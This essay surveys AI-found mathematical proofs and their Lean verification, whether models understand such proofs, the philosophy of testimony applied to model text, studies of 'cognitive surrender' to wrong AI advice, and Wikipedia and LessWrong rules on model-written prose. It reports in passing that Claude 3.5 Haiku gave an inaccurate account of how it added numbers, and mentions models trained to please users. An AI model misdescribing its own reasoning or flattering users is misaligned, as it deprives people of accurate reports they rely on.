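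In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem came less from doubts about the proof than from a desire to understand it as well as know that the theorem is true. He believed that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do so. Appel and Haken's proof deals with each arrangement separately and gives no single reason that covers them all. A proof checker can answer much of Tymoczko's objection, but it doesn't supply the understanding that Thurston thought people wanted.

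### A proof that specialists had to decipher

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. One manuscript proved Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns sets of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3 in clock arithmetic with a large number in place of 12. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. This roughly means that no efficient method exists unless a huge class of problems that seem intractable is easy. It follows that even slightly beating the standard approximations for many optimisation problems is also NP-hard.

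The proof came with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, tried to read the manuscript that night. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, quotes her reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". The manuscript relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied, and its citations were often irrelevant, which a check that the cited papers existed would not have caught.

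She studied the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of the month she was giving talks on it. She identified the main innovation as a new code, or way of encoding information, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". She also identified parts of the proof that may be useful elsewhere, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Specialists could now see where the new idea comes in and could try it on other problems, although the theorem was no more certain than it had been on 6 October.

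Some results in the release had no Lean version. One of them, presented as progress towards the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was wrong because of a sign error that a proof checker would have caught.

### Simpler refutations within days

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the 1999 conjecture that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it.

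OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n / √log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. It shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. Nobody will ever have a problem large enough to benefit from the algorithm, so the result matters for what it rules out.

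In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper but still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper acknowledges that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one. The headline doesn't distinguish this comparison from Lean's own check of the steps in the formal proof. Lean can't judge whether the formal proof and the prose mean the same thing, so the models could miss a mismatch if they share a blind spot.

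Other people's proofs are a good safeguard against this. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions with weaker bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as "elementary and self-contained". According to their statement in Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions, but the main ideas were their own. Simplifying a proof is also good evidence of understanding it, because someone who had only memorised the original couldn't tell which parts to drop.

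Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts" on the website that hosts it. A Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

Researchers also had to work out what else should change. Many had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those results have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The new algorithm yields no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one, that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2 to the power nᶜ steps for some c between 0 and 1. Choosing a replacement requires knowing why people believed the original and what they used it for, and the Lean proof contains neither.

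### Two authors explain a machine's algorithm

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively, and researchers had widely assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers both. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives the new exponents as 1.9992 and 2.9995. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, the gain is a factor of 1,000,000^0.0008, or about 1.01, before counting any extra overhead.

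Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend what Claude had found, and Claude verified their main results in Lean. The problem comes down to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. Computing those entries one at a time is slow, and the usual fast methods do unnecessary work on the rest. The new algorithm takes a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that affect only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other formulas, without success. They explain that this one works because of its sparse pattern, so other researchers now know what to look for.

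They also draw a lesson about their field, fine-grained complexity. For decades, researchers had shown how to translate 3SUM into other problems and inferred that those problems must be hard too. But a translation is also an algorithm, because anyone who can solve the other problem quickly can use it to solve 3SUM quickly. A single new method therefore sped up a network of problems. The two authors call this "a great success for fine-grained complexity", even though it refuted two of the field's central assumptions. Their claim is reasonable, because the translations were correct and only the conclusion researchers drew from them was wrong.

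### A certified theorem that people still misread

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In 2019, the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein thought they had proved it, but they withdrew their paper after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

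Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already shown why the conjecture would have this consequence. The quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the data. They conjectured that if the polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. Influence is the change from flipping a bit, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

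f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5² = 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.1² = 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and stop when the remaining bits hardly affect f. If there is always an influential bit to read, it needs to read only a few.

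Nobody had proved that such a bit must exist. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had a proof on the third day of running its research system on a non-public Anthropic model, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026) announced the result in a blog post, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He said that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because experts had gone through it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case in August, had already written an exposition of the proof. They told PSI that it extends several lines of work and brings them together "in a rather magical way".

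People still misread the theorem, despite the certificate and the experts. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. As Aaronson explains, the theorem rules out one kind of quantum speed-up that he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. It doesn't affect the best-known one, Peter Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers.

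### Answers faster than people can absorb them

Thurston's essay describes something similar from his own career. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject. He came to think he had given them answers when they wanted understanding. Later he put much more effort into helping others learn his way of thinking.

OpenAI released papers on many subjects at once. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) discusses one of them, which proposes a way to multiply large numbers in fewer steps than most experts had believed possible. Harvey believes the company's employees mostly don't understand the papers they released. Harvey came to understand the multiplication paper through long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1.

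Aaronson compares two ways of publishing such results. OpenAI posted its proofs for everyone at once, which started a race to explain them that might bring participants little credit or enjoyment. Anthropic gave its 3SUM proof to two specialists first, which let a company choose who would explain it. A group of mathematicians who advise on AI said OpenAI's release began the process of human understanding but did not complete it.

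Why should people understand a proof if a model can apply it for them? Someone who only wants to use a theorem has never needed to follow its proof. Understanding a proof helps people adapt its ideas and notice when a formal statement is the wrong one, but models can increasingly do these things too, so this reason will weaken as they improve. Thurston saw human understanding as the aim of mathematics rather than a means to more theorems, and that reason will hold however good models become.

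### Does the system that found the proof understand it?

Lean itself is a poor candidate for understanding, because its kernel applies rules to symbols according to their form, as Searle does in the Chinese Room. The system that found the proof is a better candidate, but a valid proof is not enough to show that the system understands it. A program that submitted random strings to Lean until one passed would understand none of its proofs, even though they would be as certain as anyone's.

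A blind search could not have found these results. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of just 1,000 symbols. Claude's core algorithm for 3-SAT took 14 million tokens of output, a negligible fraction of what a blind search would need. The model must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones.

On an ability-based account, this is very good evidence of understanding. PSI's system also improved its result twice while working on related problems, so it could do more than state the ideas once. The evidence is weaker if the relevant ability is explaining a proof to others. In the Unique Games manuscript, a model applied ideas brilliantly but explained them badly, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues found models that could define a concept but not apply it. The model's writing may be more at fault than its grasp of the mathematics. When Moshkovitz asked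 Astra for the properties of one component, it gathered them from claims scattered throughout the paper. But Astra is not the internal model that found the proof, so its help is only indirect evidence about what that model could have explained.

On a model-based account, understanding depends on what happened inside the system, which a finished proof doesn't record. A proof checker makes it even harder to infer understanding from the proof, because if a model can try again whenever Lean rejects a step, the final proof will be flawless even if the model's grasp was patchy. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the model's understanding could be deep but have a weak hold, with Lean compensating for the weakness. It would then be more accurate to credit the reliability to the model and Lean together. PSI also had a research system around the model, and Aaronson doesn't know how much it contributed.

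None of this evidence is relevant to someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness. They can accept that a model proved the Unique Games Conjecture and still say that nobody understood the proof until Moshkovitz and her colleagues had worked through it. Someone who defines understanding as an ability can say that the model understood it first.

### Work that nothing can check

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Most research depends on judgements of this kind, and developers can't grade them automatically to train models, as they do with proofs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence in their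 judgements.

In the August 2026 results, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs, a guesser would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time.

These scores measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks. Finding out who was right would require carrying out the projects, which could take months, and people could still argue about whether a failure was due to the idea or the execution. Baig and colleagues built the test because some people hope to automate safety research, which would require models to do this sort of work well.

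*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids relying on experts' preferences by comparing models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models received the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. These covered much the same tasks and methods as the papers researchers published in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models were not simply finding good ideas that people had missed. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought the work was to succeed.

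## Can a reader take a model's word for something?

Nobody remembers being born, so people know their own birthdays only because someone told them. Robin Hill uses this example in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and also describes a visitor who finds a restaurant by following a stranger's directions. Philosophers call it testimony when a speaker tells people something and invites them to believe it on the speaker's word. Someone who refused to rely on testimony would have to give up almost everything they know about history, medicine and geography. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) reports that most philosophers agree it is an important source of knowledge but disagree about when and how people can learn from it.

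Suppose a hiker reads on a forum, "The path over the pass is safe in October." She has never been there and doesn't know who wrote the sentence or whether a person wrote it.

### Does a hearer need reasons to trust?

David Hume argued in 1748 that people trust testimony because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. On this view, now called reductionism, a hiker who is told that a path is safe needs grounds for trust that don't come from more testimony. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, she would need to reason that the speaker is probably right because similar people have usually been right about such things.

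Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust in what other people say does not come from experience. If it did, he reasoned, it would grow as people got older, but it is strongest in young children, who have hardly any experience to reason from. Non-reductionists follow Reid in holding that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it.

Both views have problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that a reductionist who wants to check what Alice says may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. James Van Cleve answers that people often check testimony for themselves, as when someone tells them there is beer in the fridge and they find it there. He thinks it matters how often these checks confirm what people were told, not what share of testimony they have checked.

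Non-reductionists have to explain why their view doesn't justify gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A human reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe it.

A language model's text is more like the notebook than like what parents tell their children. Reid thought people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to believe one another. Neither pretraining nor training on people's ratings reliably makes a model inclined to tell the truth. So even someone who agrees with Reid about people has good reason to follow Hume and trust a model only as far as experience shows it to be reliable.

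Users can meet Hume's standard by checking a model's answers on the subjects they ask about. They can also look up its test scores, but then they are relying on the testimony of whoever ran the tests. In a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main theories of testimony justifies trusting one automatically.

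### Believing a speaker and reading an instrument

When a friend tells a hiker that the path is safe, the friend does more than supply evidence. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives the hearer a reason to believe it. Defenders of this "assurance view" contrast an assurance, which can only be given intentionally, with evidence such as a fingerprint, which shows that someone was in a shop whether or not they meant to leave it.

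Relying on an instrument is different from relying on someone's word. If the thermometer at a mountain hut is wrong, the hiker may blame whoever maintains it, but the thermometer hasn't broken its word. People can serve as instruments too. If a guide's voice shakes whenever he lies, the hiker can take the shaking as a sign that he is lying, though he never meant to give her one.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Its training text is full of things people told one another, but no speaker takes responsibility for what the model writes. *Credible LLMs* (Löschke, 2025) proposes judging models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness.

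Christopher Green thinks machines can testify. His example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an automated call from a credit card company about suspicious charges. A customer might not be able to tell it from an employee's call, and would come to believe the same thing in the same way, so Green counts both as testimony. A defender of the assurance view could reply that the company is giving its word through the machine, because it decided what the message would say and when to send it. A company that runs a chatbot, however, has normally never seen what the chatbot writes to a reader.

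Readers may not need an assurance to learn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend has assured only you, yet Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. If so, a reader could also learn from a reliable model that gives no assurances. But if the model misleads the reader, no speaker owes them an explanation.

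A source may not have to believe what it passes on, either. Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the school board requires it. She argues that the pupils come to know what they are taught, even though the teacher doesn't believe it. If Lackey is right, people can learn from models whether or not models have beliefs. Robert Audi doubts that the pupils gain knowledge this way, because their teacher would deceive them if keeping the job required it. His objection is serious for models that have learned in training to please their users.

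### The case against sharing model text

In 2025 a writer who uses the name TsviBT published an influential version of the view that models can't testify. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues roughly as follows:

1. When people read one another's words, they care above all about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it.
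3. So it can't do for communication what a person's text does.
4. So people shouldn't share it as though someone wrote it, or read it that way when others share it.

TsviBT argues that a text's origin matters even when readers know its exact words. This answers an objection to the first step, which is that readers see only the text, so two identical texts should have the same effect on them. Suppose two people post the sentence about the path. One crossed the pass last week, and the other copied the sentence from a chatbot. The hiker has much better reason to believe the first person.

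She can also respond to the two posters differently, because she can ask the walker whether there was ice on the north side or what nearly made them turn back. TsviBT compares such questions to cross-examination. Readers also keep a rough record of who is reliable about what, and TsviBT wants anyone who asserts something to stake some reputation on it. Posters who are wrong and then say it was only chatbot text in effect falsify that record.

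Readers sometimes also need to trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. But Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness, though he thought he had two. Similarly, two hikers who had asked the same chatbot about the pass could look like independent witnesses.

TsviBT complains that model text summarizes an apparent consensus without showing who saw what. Hill is less critical of this, because it can be useful to learn what many people say about a topic. How useful it is depends on the topic. A consensus about mountain weather in October is worth having, but it can't replace a report on the path's condition from someone who saw it last week.

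### Which premises hold up?

The first premise is true of only some writing. One commenter on the essay compares two posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. According to the commenter, if a model had generated both, the number would keep its value and the accounts would be worthless, whether or not readers could tell that a model wrote them.

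The second premise is weaker than it was. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, would write code and correct its own mistakes. TsviBT answered that models have whatever they need for grammar and for facts such as the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper processes that create new concepts. That claim is hard to defend in mathematics now that a model has invented the central construction in the Unique Games proof. This doesn't help the hiker, though, because a model that can prove theorems still hasn't seen the path.

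TsviBT also says that model text isn't open to inquiry. This is true of text pasted into a forum, because readers can't continue the conversation that produced it and a new conversation may go differently. Someone using a chatbot directly can ask it for examples, definitions and reasons a claim might be wrong. Its answers may clarify the claim without showing how the model reached it. When asked how it had added two numbers, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, but it had used a different one.

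Models also have track records, such as their scores on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, and these are often better documented than people's. A new version can perform differently, so a user who learned to trust the old one has to check again. But reputation also gives people a reason to be careful, because a hiker who posts false reports will lose readers. The company that runs a model can lose customers over its errors, but it is unlikely to lose them over one false sentence about a remote path.

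### Vouching for a text

A person can supply the missing responsibility by checking a model's text and vouching for it. TsviBT doubts this is ever worthwhile, arguing that someone who hasn't investigated a surprising claim in the text shouldn't post it, and someone who has could write something better themselves. There is little reason to post text that contains no surprising claims.

The second of these claims is too strong. A geologist who has studied a slope for years may write poor English, and a model's paragraph that the geologist has corrected may serve readers better than one the geologist wrote alone. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as people change more of the text. Many texts combine a model's writing with a person's edits. One LessWrong writer produced a post with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited it substantially. The post described the writer's teenage years online.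 That description would have been worthless if it had come from a model, but the writer's earlier draft contained the same words.

Whether a person can honestly adopt a model's sentence as their own depends on what it claims. A geologist can check "The slope is stable in dry weather" and then vouch for it. But someone who didn't cross the pass last week can't honestly adopt "I crossed the pass last week", however carefully they proofread it.

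A person can also start a process without vouching for what it produces. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, defines adopting a text as knowingly putting it forward as one's own. She imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an automated agent to promote a candidate. Weeks later, the agent writes and posts its own message supporting the candidate. The volunteer wanted posts of this kind but never saw this one, so it is doubtful that they adopted it.

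A commenter on the essay objected that even if models have minds, the text a person shares from one "is not your testimony". Another commenter noted that nearly the same would apply to a human ghostwriter who expanded someone's rough draft, and that ghostwriting caused less trouble because it was expensive. No improvement in models can refute the first commenter's objection, so it is more durable than TsviBT's second premise. But a poster can meet it without having composed the text, by having good grounds for it and being willing to answer questions about it. Listeners already hold politicians to speeches that other people wrote. Several forums have since built rules on arguments like TsviBT's.

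### Reasons one can inspect, and sources one can rely on

A person can have good grounds for a belief without knowing the reasons for it. Hila distinguishes justification that a person can inspect from the reliable transmission of what others have justified. For example, someone who follows a proof that there are different sizes of infinity can inspect the reasons for believing it, while someone who accepts the result because mathematicians do is relying on transmission.

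A community needs both understanding and trust. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineers' work, and the engineers use equations without proving them all. This is reasonable as long as people meet high standards in their own fields, because then somebody understands the bridge even if the commuters don't.

Suppose the engineer, like the pharmacist who stopped asking why, accepts a model's calculation without checking it. The commuters still trust the engineer, but the inspection they are counting on hasn't happened. If many engineers do this, errors can spread through the profession. Hila argues that this gets worse as models improve, because people have less incentive to reason through a task when the model's answer is nearly always correct. Models would then also have fewer examples of good human reasoning to learn from.

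Hila concedes that the process might correct itself, because a shortage of reliable knowledge would make careful reasoning valuable again. The prediction about what models can learn from also fits some fields better than others. Mathematicians can add machine-checked proofs to the record that no one has reasoned through, but nothing similar exists for most of what engineers, doctors and historians need to know. How quickly any of this happens depends partly on whether people notice when a model is wrong.

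### Do readers notice wrong answers?

Readers often judge an unfamiliar writer by whether the writing sounds knowledgeable, but a language model can sound knowledgeable about anything. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people respond to wrong answers from an AI assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were right.

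Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 participants. Those who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% with faulty advice. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even when the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of the assistant's advice "cognitive surrender".

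The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because some of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure. According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article about the study, right answers from the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 15. If the assistant is right a proportion a of the time, the average change is

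25a − 15(1 − a) = 40a − 15.

This is positive whenever a is above 0.375, so even a rather poor assistant would raise people's average score if they kept behaving as they did in the experiment. Relying on a good one is reasonable. But people followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, which should worry anyone who depends on them to check a model's work.

Shaw and Nave report that faulty AI advice still lowered accuracy in a second experiment, which gave half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, and in a third, which offered incentives. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, while those who enjoy thinking hard or scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to. Across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according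 to *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw stresses that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". That tone may well contribute, but comparing right and wrong advice doesn't isolate its effect. The puzzles were short, and participants could have checked every answer by thinking for a minute. The hiker can't check the path that way, so she has even less chance of spotting a mistake.

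### Feeling informed

A correct explanation can also mislead readers if it leaves them thinking they understand more than they do. Psychologists knew of this problem before chatbots. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's finding that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. It also describes a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of its decisions, but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

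Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs meant to make students think. Students who used the ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Those who received guided hints learned the most. Explanations presented as coming from the student's future self took more mental effort, but students who received them judged their own understanding most accurately. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar mismatch in an earlier study. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they were more engaged, but scored lower on a test than a control group that studied in traditional ways.

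Other results suggest the opposite. *Beyond Access* (2026) asked statistics undergraduates to rate their own understanding, then subtracted from each rating the student's score on questions answered without help. A positive difference meant the student was overconfident.

| Group | Overconfident | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Unrestricted use | 19% | 39% | 42% |
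| Guided use | 21% | 43% | 36% |

Students who used a model freely were overconfident less often than students without one, and tended to underrate themselves instead. Perhaps working with the model showed them how much they couldn't do alone, though the ratings don't show why. *The calculator analogy* also cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement. So using a model doesn't always produce an illusion of understanding, and the effect seems to depend largely on what the student has to do. When working without help, the guided group in *Beyond Access* did better than the group that had no model, despite reporting less practice time.

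People can also overestimate their understanding without using a chatbot. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) found that people who learned least from an explainer video overestimated what they had learned, while those who learned most slightly underestimated it. Some of this pattern is bound to appear by chance, because the lowest-scoring group includes people who were unlucky on the test. But participants appeared to judge their knowledge more accurately after working through a demanding task on the video's content.

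## What standards should machine-generated writing meet?

Suppose an ecologist dictates notes from her newt survey, a language model drafts an article from them, and she checks every claim against her field records. English Wikipedia would reject the article, and LessWrong would probably require her to label it as machine-written. A scientific journal could publish it if she disclosed the model's role. European Union law would normally let her publish it without a label.

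The rules differ because their makers had different aims. Some wanted to keep errors out, while others wanted authors to mean what they publish, wanted to save readers' time, or thought readers should know whether a person wrote the text. The ecologist checks for factual errors, but her checking doesn't tell readers who wrote the article, and it may not catch a sentence that misstates what she thinks.

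### Keeping errors out

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. Their previous rule had covered only new articles generated from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Information Age, citing the news site 404 Media, reports a vote of 40 to 2. German Wikipedia had passed a similar ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

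Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models justifies the ban on the ground that such text often violates the site's core content policies. Those policies require articles to be neutral, to rest on reliable sources that readers can check, and to contain no original research. The guideline has two exceptions:

- Editors may have a model suggest copyedits to their own writing, and may use some of the suggestions after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
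- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, anyone who stores the raw translation on the site while working on it must tag it for review by a person skilled in both languages.

The copyediting exception in Wikipedia's guideline soon became narrower. An early version allowed "refinements", but the version that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a few days later allows only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that a model can change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it.

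Wikipedia would reject the ecologist's article no matter who wrote it, because her counts are original research. If she had instead dictated a summary of other people's published studies to the model, Wikipedia's ban on model-written prose would still apply, even if every sentence matched its source. Wikipedia would allow the summary if she had typed it herself and accepted a few grammar corrections from the model. It would also allow a model's translation of an article she had written for Spanish Wikipedia, once she had checked it.

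Wikipedia already required every claim to match its source, but checking that takes work, so to protect accuracy it also bans generated drafts, including accurate ones. Wiki Education, a charity that trains new contributors, looked for signs of AI in 3,078 new articles and flagged 178, or about 6%, according to its report on 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The charity warns that generated text often fails verification, meaning that the cited source doesn't support the sentence. A reviewer can find this out only by reading the source. If a model can produce a page of such sentences in seconds, volunteers who have to check each one will fall behind, and banning the drafts takes little effort and prevents that.

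This defence depends on how often models are wrong. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, relied on it in June 2026 to explain why AI should not edit articles directly. He accepts that newer models hallucinate less but still calls the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

LessWrong's first rule, from March 2025, dealt with errors by giving authors a duty to verify. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required people who used a model as a writing assistant to vouch for everything in the result and to leave out anything they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand. The ecologist meets all of these conditions. A duty to verify serves accuracy better than a ban because it excludes only unchecked claims. But only the author knows whether the checking took place, so moderators have little to act on until somebody finds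 a mistake.

### Meaning what one publishes

The model might write, "Surprisingly, the ponds nearest the road had the fewest newts." The ecologist's records confirm the counts, but she had expected this result, so "surprisingly" misrepresents her expectations. She could easily miss this error if she checked only the numbers.

LessWrong's moderators were thinking of this sort of sentence when they replaced their rule in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) draws on the argument that model text is not testimony, but takes no position on whether there is thinking behind a model's words. The moderators' argument requires only that the named author didn't produce them. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author has to admit that they didn't write it and aren't that confident, the post has misled people about what the author believes.

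The 2026 rule divides text as follows:

| Counts as a model's output | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | A person's text that a model edited lightly |
| A person's text that a model edited substantially | A person's text containing facts, arguments or examples that a model helped to find |
| A model's text that a person then edited | Computer code |

Authors must put a model's output in a marked block that names the model, or in a labelled, collapsible section. These blocks can make up any share of a post, but a new user who fills a post with them is unlikely to get it approved.

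The ecologist's case came up almost at once. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who studied Othello-GPT, wrote in the comments that he often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to a model along with samples of his writing, and edits the result. A literal reading of the rule would put the whole post in a block, because a model wrote the text and a person edited it. Nanda objected that readers would take the block as a sign to ignore its contents.

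Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the site, replied that he hadn't been thinking of dictation and that lightly edited transcripts need no block. He put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. So if the ecologist dictated the article roughly as it should read, and the model only removed her hesitations and moved a section, she can post it as her own. If she dictated notes, and the model turned "road ponds low, but counted those last" into a paragraph, she needs a block, however carefully she checked the facts.

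Nanda asked whether an author could declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. A defender of the policy agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust authors to apply it, having seen both new and experienced members misjudge their own posts. Authors can instead ask a moderator to review a heavily edited post before publication and grant an exception. This is reasonable for a forum with a few moderators and a steady supply of regulars, but it wouldn't work for a site the size of Wikipedia.

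Some employers rely on the author's judgement. Sophie Alpert's policy for engineers, which Willison (2026) recommends in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, lets them use models but requires them to stand behind every idea and sentence in a document. If a colleague asks what a line means, "AI wrote that" is not an acceptable answer. Alpert reasons that every rewrite changes the meaning, and that a model has a less detailed picture than the author of what the author meant.

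The ecologist can meet this standard, but besides checking her facts she has to ask whether she would say each sentence herself, which would mean cutting "surprisingly". The standard suits a workplace because colleagues know one another and can ask the author in person. They will soon stop trusting an author who often can't answer. Readers of an anonymous forum post have much less chance to ask.

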